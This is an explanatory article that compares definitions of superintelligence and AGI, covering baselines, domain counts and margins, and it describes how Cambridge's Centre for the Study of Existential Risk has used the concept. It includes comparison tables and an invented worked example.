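# Superintelligence as outperforming humans across most domains, and how the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk uses the idea

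## What does it mean to outperform humans across most domains?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms humans across a wide range of domains. A domain is any field of activity where performance can be compared, such as mathematics, persuasion or planning. The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human thinking, quotes this passage. Other writers prefer "many domains" or "most", and they compare the machine with anyone from a typical adult to an entire research field. A system could therefore meet one definition and fall far short of another.

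Much of the interest in the idea comes from people who study existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is an interdisciplinary research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies such risks from AI, biology and environmental damage, and looks for ways to reduce them. According to ITPro's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines*, the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the centre.

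Narrow AI performs well in one domain or a few. The standard example is a program that plays a single game. CSER's introductory web page *risks from artificial intelligence* says such a program cannot adapt to broader challenges without significant redesign. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence exceeds that level, though authors disagree about where AGI ends and superintelligence begins.

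### Which humans, how many domains, how much better, at what

The phrase "outperforms humans" leaves open which humans are the baseline, how many domains are covered, how large the margin is and what kinds of task count. Many authors settle only some of these questions. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might come after AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask on what tasks and compared to which humans a machine is "super", but leave most of the detail outside their scope.

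What it means to outperform humans probably depends most on which humans are the baseline. At the modest end, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "a well-educated adult" and explicitly excludes the combined knowledge of all such adults. These baselines are for AGI. The baseline for superintelligence is higher, and how much higher varies by author.

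*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses percentiles to define levels of performance. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a superintelligence outperforms 100% of humans. The comparison is with skilled adults because most people have never tried to write a proof or diagnose a rare disease, so a machine can beat the median person at those tasks without being very good at them. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

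Genewein and colleagues set the bar well above the best individual human. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. They fix the date because people with better tools can do more, so "human performance" rises with technology. Without a fixed date, humans could in the extreme case match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the problem.

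Some critics think no choice of baseline is adequate. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people vary so much in culture, schooling and access to tools that "human-level" is a sociological comparison with no fixed reference point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the more practical objection that when "human" is unspecified, a claim of superiority can succeed because the claimant has picked a favourable group without saying so. This second objection is much weaker when an author names a sample, as Burnell and colleagues do, because anyone can then check the comparison, even if a different sample would have been just as reasonable.

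*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a deeper objection. It argues that human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised abilities that evolved under particular pressures, so there is no reason to treat it as the natural standard for machines. It proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new skills, including skills no human has. This seems right as advice on what engineers should aim for, but it is less convincing as a reason to drop the human comparison altogether, because finding out whether machines could outcompete people requires comparing them with people.

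"Many", "most" and "all" domains are different standards of breadth. "Many domains", the phrase on CSER's page, sets no limit on how many other domains a system may fail in. "Most" is a proportion, so it means nothing without a total number of domains. A claim about "all" domains is the easiest to refute, since a single failure is enough. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a sample definition that requires all human cognitive skills at a level better than the smartest humans, but it defines AGI rather than superintelligence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, separate these standards by grading generality in levels. In their scale, as reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an agent that can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains is one level below an agent that can do everything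 in all of them.

Morris and colleagues decline to specify how large a majority should count as "most". They expect the figure to be very high but probably short of 100%, because individual humans are considered generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven.

The margin by which a system must outperform humans gets less attention. A system slightly better than the best human has outperformed them, but it has not "greatly exceeded" them in Bostrom's sense. Morris and colleagues require only that the system beat everyone. Genewein and colleagues want a clear step change, and they also want the machine to finish the same work perhaps ten times faster than the experts, or faster still. Yet they concede that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, and never above it, would arguably count as a form of superintelligence. No human is an expert in everything, so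 a machine that was would surpass every individual even if it never exceeded the best human in any one field. The margin in each domain may therefore matter little if a system is broad enough.

Most of these definitions cover only cognitive work. Morris and colleagues treat physical skills as a bonus that widens a system's generality, and Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch, so a machine could meet either definition without any physical skills. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much valuable work is manual, so the charter, read literally, calls for robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such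 as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price, and that law or custom might stop a system from doing a job it is capable of. Such a system could fail to meet an economic definition for reasons unrelated to its ability.

### Why a chess program fails however well it plays

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, reached superhuman strength after three days of playing against itself. It would still have been narrow AI after another three years of practice, because more skill at Go would have increased its lead over humans in that game but not the number of domains in which it outperformed them. Without the phrase "many domains", the definition of superintelligence would include a pocket calculator. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) gave a historical explanation for the phrase, which is that computers have long outperformed people in narrow fields, from arithmetic to chess.

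Morris and colleagues classify AI systems in a grid, with rows for levels of performance and columns for narrow and general systems. They place the chess program Stockfish and the protein-folding system AlphaFold in the bottom row, "superhuman", but in the narrow column. They call a system superintelligence only if it reaches that row in the general column. Genewein and colleagues likewise rule out AlphaFold and AlphaGo by name. Bostrom used the word a little more broadly, allowing for "domain-specific" superintelligences, though that qualifier marks the same distinction between narrow and general systems. *AI as IA* applies his label to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997.

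Morris and colleagues require that a general system also be able to learn new skills and tell when it needs to ask for help. This rules out a bundle of thousands of fixed, narrow programs, which could outperform humans on a long list of tasks but couldn't handle one its builders had not foreseen.

### How many domains are there?

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level. These games could count as three domains or as one, board games. AlphaZero is narrow either way. But for a system with a wide, uneven range of abilities, how domains are counted can determine whether it outperforms humans across most of them.

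Whether a system succeeds in most domains can depend on how the domains are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues divided cognition into ten domains worth ten points each and scored GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer systems have long since overtaken. It took more than half the points in five domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and hearing. If we assume, for illustration, that more than half the points counts as success, GPT-5 succeeded in five domains out of ten, which is not "most". But two of the ten were the storage and retrieval of long-term memories, where it scored zero and four. If we combine these into a single domain, GPT-5 still fails it, with four points out of twenty, but it has now succeeded in five domains out of nine, which is "most".

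Both the merged and unmerged versions are defensible. Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, drawn from psychology and neuroscience, but they have one entry for memory where Hendrycks and colleagues have three.

Domains can be split almost indefinitely, and if they are split finely enough, probably no system would ever outperform humans in all of them. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked chess position in which White has extra pieces but no way of using them. A human player can see that the game is a draw, while Stockfish rates White as clearly winning. If judging blocked positions is a domain, people are better at it than one of the strongest chess programs in the world.

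Blocked positions are rare, so it is reasonable to count them for little, but then someone has to assign weights as well as draw up the list. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally to reward breadth, then add up the points. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that addition lets brilliance in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. He takes the same domain scores and averages over a range of rules, from the ordinary mean to the harmonic mean, which falls close to zero if any single score does. GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%, mostly because of its zero for memory storage. (The 58% comes from an earlier version of the scores; the later total is 57%.)

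The Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as theoretical grounding, avoids the need to pick a list of domains, at least in theory. It defines intelligence as average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones, so nobody can leave out an inconvenient domain. But the average also includes infinitely many tasks that no person will ever care about. Genewein and colleagues mention the natural fix, which is to keep only tasks of "current and future human interest", but then somebody must decide which tasks those are, which brings back the problem of picking a list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes this as a problem of power, because performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and the party making the claim usually chooses the set.

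The phrase "most domains" is still meaningful. If a system beat the chosen humans at everything on every sensible list of domains, merging domains could not change the result, and splitting them would matter only if it exposed a weakness that the broader domains had hidden. The phrase is harder to apply when a system has uneven ability, often called jaggedness, and is far ahead of people at some tasks but behind them at others. We can't say whether such a system is better than humans in most domains until someone lists the domains and assigns them weights.

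### Consciousness, agency and goals

All the definitions so far concern what a system can do, so a system with no conscious experience could count as superintelligent. Bostrom said explicitly that his definition left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Morris and colleagues hold as a principle that AGI should be defined by its capabilities rather than the processes behind them, partly because scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine, and nobody could apply a definition that required it.

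Agency, roughly the capacity to act on one's own initiative, is also separate from ability. Morris and colleagues have a second scale for it, which runs from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose among them, and they might keep a very capable system as a consultant that acts only when asked. OpenAI's charter is the exception, because its definition includes "highly autonomous". Read strictly, that definition would exclude a system that could answer any question better than any human but did nothing else.

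Goals are easier to confuse with ability, because some of the abilities on these lists involve pursuing goals. The ten that Burnell and colleagues list include planning and other skills that support goal-directed behaviour. A system that beat humans on every item would therefore be very good at working out how to reach a goal that somebody gave it. Whether it would pursue any goal unprompted, and which one, depends on what Burnell and colleagues call its propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. They count willingness to take risks and alignment with human values as propensities, and they want separate tests for them because a high score for planning does not reveal either.

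## Where did the definition come from, and how do rival definitions differ?

The first well-known version of the definition is about fifty years older than Bostrom's book. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Irving John Good (1965) imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His definition requires the machine to outperform even the cleverest person, by a wide margin, in every intellectual activity.

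Good's argument depends on the word "all". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities must also be better at designing machines, and it could then design something better still. He called the likely result an intelligence explosion. Later definitions that say "most" or "practically every" don't quite support this argument, because machine design could be one of the exceptions, although it would be strange for a system to beat people at nearly everything except engineering.

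Good was hopeful about ultraintelligent machines, and wrote that human survival depended on building one early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. His definition does not require docility, so a machine could be ultraintelligent and uncontrollable.

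### Bostrom's wordings of 1998 and 2014

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He specifically included social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. The word "practically" allows a machine a single odd weakness, but not in one of the fields he listed. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but hopeless with people would not qualify.

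In the same year, Bostrom (1998) wrote "greatly outperforms" instead of "much smarter than" in *FAQ*, a text he sent to a mailing list. Performance is easier to test because two people can compare results without first agreeing on what it means to be smart.

Bostrom's 2014 definition compares machines with "humans" rather than "the best human brains", and it drops the three abilities named in 1998. Read literally, the later definition is easier to meet, because a machine could qualify by far outperforming ordinary people even if it were behind the leading specialists. Bostrom probably didn't intend this change, but anyone who quotes only the later definition leaves it unclear which humans the machine must outperform.

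Bostrom also changed how he treated groups. In 1998 he ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things no individual can, but he did not consider them intellects, and in many fields they do worse than one brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In his 2014 book he described three forms of superintelligence, one of which is a group.

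The first form, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, only faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book. Bostrom had earlier called this "weak" superintelligence and gave the example of a human mind copied onto a computer and run a thousand times faster.

Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and also much better at thinking. It corresponds to "strong" superintelligence in the 1998 text. Bostrom treated it separately because, he argued, speeding up a dog's brain would never make it equivalent to a human one, so there may be minds that a human brain couldn't match at any speed. He admitted that the line between weak and strong might not be clear-cut.

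The collective form consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains is vastly better than that of any current cognitive system. Today's companies and research communities don't qualify, because they are among the current systems it must outperform. With this form, Bostrom moved the baseline from the best individual to the best existing organisation, as several later definitions also do.

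### AGI as paid work

Most of the rival definitions began as definitions of AGI. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technologies for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain" in complexity and speed and can work wherever people would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to Burnell and colleagues. "Rival or surpass" covers both human-level and superhuman machines, so the term AGI has overlapped with superintelligence since its first use.

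OpenAI's charter keeps that overlap. It defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most valuable work, so a system that only equalled people at their jobs would not qualify. The definition has practical consequences because OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project has suitable values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Whether the promise ever applies could therefore depend on which humans and which work OpenAI means, and the charter doesn't specify either.

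OpenAI's other statements don't settle the matter. *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work or autonomy. A system without a robot body could fit this wording and still be unable to do the economy's manual work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but uses the terms AGI and superintelligence without defining either.

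Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a more concrete economic test for what he calls artificial capable intelligence. The AI receives $100,000 and has several months to make $1 million. Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on long, real-world tasks, but object that the test is narrower than OpenAI's definition and that aiming only for profit could encourage harmful behaviour.

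### AGI as a ladder

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI before proposing their levels, then matched several of those definitions to the levels. They placed the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at the "emerging" level, which requires a system to be equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Legg's early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, best fits "competent". OpenAI's definition best fits "exceptional", one level below superintelligence. Two people may therefore agree about what machines can do but disagree about whether AGI exists, because they define it differently.

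A system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, for instance, Morris and colleagues judged leading chatbots "competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "emerging" at most other tasks, so they rated the chatbots "emerging" overall.

Morris and colleagues expect a superintelligence, the top level of their scale, to have some abilities that people lack, perhaps decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. It would outperform 100% of humans at these by default. But bats outperform 100% of humans at echolocation, which is little evidence of how they compare with us in general. It seems best to require superiority on human tasks and treat such abilities as an addition to it, not a substitute.

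Outperforming "100% of humans" is also difficult to verify. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the levels, describe a system that scores at the 99th percentile of a human sample in all ten abilities they consider. They mention the stronger requirement of matching the best score in the sample, but warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Even a large representative sample would probably not include the best mathematician in the world.

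*Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the ladder for having only two values for generality, "narrow" and "general". This is a serious gap for a definition of superintelligence, because breadth is what separates superintelligence from a chess program. The ladder has six levels of performance, including one for no AI, but only one cut-off for breadth, and nobody has established where it lies.

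*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the ladder with making the standard harder to shift, because the ladder has several levels. It also points out that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of tests, and that both remain linked to Google DeepMind, which wrote the framework and builds some of the systems it would be rating.

### Beating people who have a year

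In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) defines a "t-AGI" as a system that can outperform most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have a time t for each one. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects and judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and a one-hour AGI at exams, diagnosing patients and most tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-month AGI would have to outperform them at tasks such as founding a startup and making new scientific discoveries. The time limit applies only to the humans, and Ngo deliberately leaves open how long the system runs or how many copies of it there are.

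He compares machines with experts because most people have too little experience of most tasks. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults for the same reason.

Ngo adds a second number, the number of people, to describe superhuman systems. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could beat all of humanity working together for a year. He thinks a year is enough because people can almost always divide longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into shorter pieces. One reader replied that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes more than a year, and that a machine unable to learn new professions would leave people with work to do.

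Another reader raised what is probably the bigger problem, that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. He thought language models would soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which would take a person a month, but would never manage a month of original research on a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but predicted that it would master them closer together than one would otherwise expect. The framework depends on this prediction. If it is badly wrong, a system could be a one-month AGI for reading but only a one-hour AGI for invention, and no single value of t would describe it.

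### Beating a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues define AGI and superintelligence together. They define AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because existing models already are.

Genewein and colleagues equate their standard, roughly the median individual performance of today's humans, with the "competent" level of Morris and colleagues. But that level uses the median of adults who have the relevant skill. The difference is small for conversation but much larger for programming, because the median human can't program.

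They define superintelligence as having superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. "Superhuman" here means better than a large collective of experts. They take the collective's ability to be the best that any well-coordinated group from the entire human population could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. Their example is tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology, a group about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation.

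The comparison is with a group of people because one AI system may run as millions of copies at once. This makes it unclear whether a person or an organisation is the fair comparison, but a system that outperforms the organisation also outperforms the person.

Ngo's human group looks far stronger. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, Genewein and colleagues' group does 300,000 person-years of work, and Ngo's eight billion people do more than 25,000 times as much in a year. But extra people help only when they can split up the work, and a group with ten years can run experiments that take longer than a year. Ngo also sets no date for the technology, so his eight billion people could presumably use AI themselves, which Genewein and colleagues prevent by setting the date at 2010.

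Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which needs no date. It counts a system as superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with the help of a large group of humans. In chess, for example, a program would meet this standard if a grandmaster and the program together won no more games than the program alone. The humans may use any tools they like, so the standard rises automatically as technology improves. It would be higher than the standard set by the expert group, and perhaps much higher if people with AI assistance can keep contributing for a long time.

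They set this definition aside because it could mislead readers into thinking that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no useful thinking, they would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. This objection is mostly to the name, and a different name would answer much of it. A more practical difficulty is that a human group might fail to improve on the machine because the group was badly organised, and a tester would have to rule that out.

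Sources differ on where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* uses "AGI" for the combined intelligence of large collections of top human experts, and "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. A machine that only just equalled such a collection would count as AGI under this definition, whereas Genewein and colleagues would place it far above AGI, on the edge of superintelligence. Their agreement with the levels framework is also weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks, because Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers.

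### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Human baseline | Breadth | Margin | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligence | The cleverest individual | All | "Far" | Intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | "Practically every" field | "Much smarter" | Includes science, wisdom and social skills |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans" | "Virtually all" domains | "Greatly" | Cognitive domains of interest |
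| OpenAI, AGI | "Humans" | Most | Any | Economically valuable work |
| Morris and colleagues, competent AGI | The median skilled adult | Most, probably a very high share | None; equality is enough | Cognitive, including learning |
| Morris and colleagues, superintelligence | Every human | Most, probably a very high share | Any | Cognitive, plus some that no human can do |
| Ngo, superintelligence | All of humanity, working together for a year | Most | Any | Cognitive |
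| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | The median human | Most | None; rough equality is enough | Cognitive |
| Genewein and colleagues, superintelligence | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Virtually all | A reliable win, about ten times faster | Domains of human interest and activity |
| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | The same system with a large human group | General intelligence as a whole | The humans add virtually nothing | Domains of human interest and activity |

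### One invented system, several verdicts

Suppose a system runs without supervision and has the abilities below. The numbers are invented. A percentile of 100 means the system beats every human by a wide margin, and the third column shows whether it would also beat the ten-year expert group.

| Domain | Percentile among skilled adults | Beats the expert group? | Share of paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
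| Mathematics | 100 | Yes | 2% |
| Programming | 100 | Yes | 10% |
| Scientific research | 100 | No | 5% |
| Medical diagnosis | 100 | No | 6% |
| Legal analysis | 100 | No | 5% |
| Writing | 100 | No | 8% |
| Persuasion | 100 | No | 12% |
| Long-term planning | 95 | No | 20% |
| Learning unfamiliar skills | 60 | No | 0% |
| Skilled manual work | 0 | No | 32% |

This system is not an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense, because the best human planners and learners outperform it. It probably fails Bostrom's 1998 definition too, because it beats the best people in seven of the nine cognitive domains, which is hardly "practically every" domain. Whether it meets his 2014 definition is less certain. If "humans" means typical adults, the system is far ahead of them in eight domains and modestly ahead in the ninth, learning, so the answer depends on whether eight out of nine is "virtually all".

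OpenAI's definition depends mostly on the last column. Learning is the system's weakest mental ability, but this doesn't affect the result because nobody in this invented economy pays for learning as such. The system counts as AGI because it outperforms the median skilled worker in domains that make up 68% of paid work. If it is compared with the best worker in each domain instead, the share falls to 48% and it no longer qualifies.

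The system's rating varies most under the levels of Morris and colleagues, which cover only the nine cognitive domains, weighted equally here. If "most" means at least 75%, the system needs seven domains, and it is a superintelligence because it beats everyone in seven. At 80% it needs eight, and its eighth-best result is the 95th percentile, so it is an expert AGI. At 90% it needs all nine, and its 60th percentile in learning makes it a competent AGI. Raising the threshold by fifteen percentage points therefore lowers the system by three levels. Morris and colleagues expect the right threshold to be very high, so they would perhaps choose "competent".

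They also leave open whether some abilities should be required. If learning new skills were required, and had to meet the standard of each level, the system would be a competent AGI at any threshold.

Ngo's scale requires a time limit. If the people in these comparisons had up to a month for each task, and skilled adults count as experts, the system is a one-month AGI because it beats most of them in all nine domains. It is almost certainly not a superintelligence by his definition. Even if beating the ten-year expert group also meant beating all of humanity given a year, the system would do so only in mathematics and programming.

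By the standards of Genewein and colleagues, the system is clearly AGI and, for the same reason, far from superintelligence. It also fails the obsolescence test, because a group of humans could improve the system's results by taking over the planning.

So depending on the definition, the system is a superintelligence, an AGI of some kind or arguably not even an AGI, even though its abilities are not in dispute. Its table of scores is more informative than any of these labels. Morris and colleagues seem to accept this, because they suggest that developers document the different levels a model reaches across tasks.

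### Should people be the yardstick at all?

Some researchers would abandon the comparison with humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Judah Goldfeder, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun and two colleagues, makes the fullest case for doing so. One of its examples is that programs that aren't especially hard to write can beat Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player in history. The paper concludes that humans are bad at chess, and that Carlsen seems good only because we compare him with other humans.

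Walking, by contrast, comes easily to people but has been very hard for machines, because people evolved to walk over a long time and did not evolve to play chess. "Better than humans" is therefore a low bar in some domains and a high one in others, regardless of how difficult the tasks are for a computer. This is a good reason not to treat a human percentile as a measure of intelligence in the abstract.

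Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected in December 2025 to the claim that human intelligence is not general. They said it confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* replies that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This dispute matters much less for superintelligence than for the word "general" in AGI, because a machine can outperform humans across most domains whether or not humans are general.

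The paper also requires a good definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and it finds that each of the popular definitions of AGI fails at least one of these conditions. It rejects OpenAI's because testing performance across most valuable work would require an ever-growing set of tasks. It lists the same sentence again, credited to Morris and colleagues, but identifies a different fault. It rejects the levels framework as infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform that well at so many tasks.

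This last claim rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. A system that spreads its resources over many tasks should therefore do worse at each one than a system that specializes in it. That may well be true, but a superintelligence only has to outperform people, not the best possible specialized system. A general system could be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and still be better at it than every biologist.

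The paper itself notes that some seemingly general models work by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. If a definition considers only what a system can do, specialised parts that work as one system are as broad as any other system with the same abilities. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to building one uniform algorithm for everything than to the possibility of a system that outperforms humans across most domains.

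*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* proposes replacing the concept of AGI with that of an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. The invented system's scores don't show whether it would qualify, because they measure what it can do now, not what it could learn to do. Its mediocre score for learning suggests it might not.

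This proposal relies on comparison with humans more than its argument suggests. "Exceed humans at any task humans can do" is such a comparison, and it brings back Good's "all", now applied to what a machine could learn. The proposal also leaves "useful" undefined, so someone still has to decide which tasks matter. Its advantage is that a tester could measure learning speed on a few unfamiliar tasks without first listing every domain.

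Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, objects to the label for another reason. The original ChatGPT of 2022 was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way that earlier AI was not. The term was based on the assumption that generality and human-level ability would arrive together, and they didn't. People then coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence" for the new systems, which sounds like AGI but means something different. Others avoid the difficulty by talking about transformative AI, which they define by the size of its effect on society.

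## What has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said about superintelligence?

CSER has written that AI may become superior to humans "in many domains", but it did not offer this as a definition of superintelligence. Neither its main web page on AI nor its 2021 evidence to Parliament defines the word. Researchers at the centre have used a much stricter definition in their own work, and have also called the concept vague.

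### Good's machine and the founding of CSER

The idea for CSER came from a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011. Hebden (2015) recounts in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* that Huw Price shared the taxi with Jaan Tallinn, who told him that he spent much of his time trying to get people to pay attention to the risks of AI. Price later brought Tallinn together with Martin Rees in Cambridge, and the three agreed to set up a centre. Its website went live in June 2012, but the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, dates the founding to November 2012. The centre was mostly a network of people for nearly three years, until the first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

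In November 2012, a University of Cambridge article introduced the project through Good's 1965 paper and equated his ultra-intelligent machine with what people now call AGI. This lowers Good's standard a long way, since AGI usually means only roughly human-level ability. The equation is in the article's own text, not in a quotation from Price, who spoke of the moment "when intelligence escapes the constraints of biology" without specifying a level of ability.

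Price and Tallinn argued that such machines are possible because brains show that matter can think. A brain fits inside a skull, so thinking requires only limited complexity, and they considered it irresponsible to assume that computers would never reach or pass that limit. This is a reasonable argument that a machine could be as capable as a person, but a weaker argument that it could be more capable, because a computer could be more complex than a brain without being better than people at anything in particular.

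According to the same article, the critical point might come when computers match people at writing programs and developing their own technologies. A machine could have human-level skill in those two fields and still be bad at law or persuasion, so the founders' account of when the danger might start did not require a machine to be good at many things. Good, by contrast, had assumed a machine that was already far better than people at everything.

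Price also compared humanity's possible future with the situation of gorillas, which he said are going extinct because humans control the environment to suit themselves, not because people are hostile to them. He did not say how many abilities a machine would need to gain that kind of control, or how far ahead of people it would have to be.

Rees had been more sceptical. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he placed the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Both expected a "singularity", a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, and Rees likened this to the Christian belief in the Rapture. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a history of thinking about existential risk from AI, calls his scepticism "perfectly reasonable" because the early claims had no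 formal theory or observations behind them. Hebden also credits Rees with CSER's early move into synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering, so superintelligence was never the centre's only concern.

### Conferences and advisers

CSER co-organised and co-sponsored an invitation-only conference in Cambridge called "Machine Superintelligence & Humanity". The programme, CSER's *Rustat Conferences*, is undated, but the conference probably took place in 2016 or later, because the programme lists Price as academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge AI research centre that CSER launched in 2016. Rees chaired the opening session, which included one talk on the route from AI to superintelligence and another on AGI and existential risk. Demis Hassabis spoke in a session on creativity, and other sessions dealt with consciousness, regulation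 and theology.

The programme uses the terms "superintelligence" and "AGI" without defining either, but the title of one session, "Human-AI Equivalence and Beyond", suggests that the organisers thought of machines first equalling people and then overtaking them.

Three of CSER's advisers, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Stephen Hawking, also used the word in an article they wrote with the physicist Frank Wilczek. CSER's undated news item *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines* links to the article, but the centre's own summary refers only to "artificial intelligence", and "superintelligence" appears only in the article's title. Russell gave a talk at CSER about what would happen if people created an AGI. Chace, in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*, explains an AGI as a machine with human-level cognitive abilities.

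"Human-level AI" was another common term. In 2015, Hebden reported that some leading developers expected it within 30 to 40 years, while others thought it would take as long as 300. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, told her he found it fascinating when top experts disagreed so much. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what "human-level" meant.

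### "Many domains" on CSER's AI page

CSER's web page about risks from AI has the closest thing to a definition from the centre itself. The page is undated, but CSER probably wrote most of it around late 2017 or early 2018, because it mentions AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2017, and names Hawking, who died in March 2018, as one of the centre's advisers. The centre has since redesigned its website. Its current home page describes a mission to study and reduce existential and global catastrophic risks, and doesn't mention AI.

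On its AI page, CSER forecasts that AI systems "may become superior to human performance in many domains" as their power and generality increase. It doesn't give such systems a name. It also doesn't specify whose performance it means, so the comparison could be with a typical adult or with the best specialist in each field.

A few lines earlier, CSER writes that a narrow system may be "far superior" to humans in its one domain, but the sentence about many domains omits "far". Read literally, the forecast would come true if AI systems became slightly better than people in many domains, which is well below Bostrom's standard of greatly exceeding them in virtually all. The page is an introduction for the general public, so CSER probably didn't choose the wording with this difference in mind, but it matters to anyone using the sentence as a definition.

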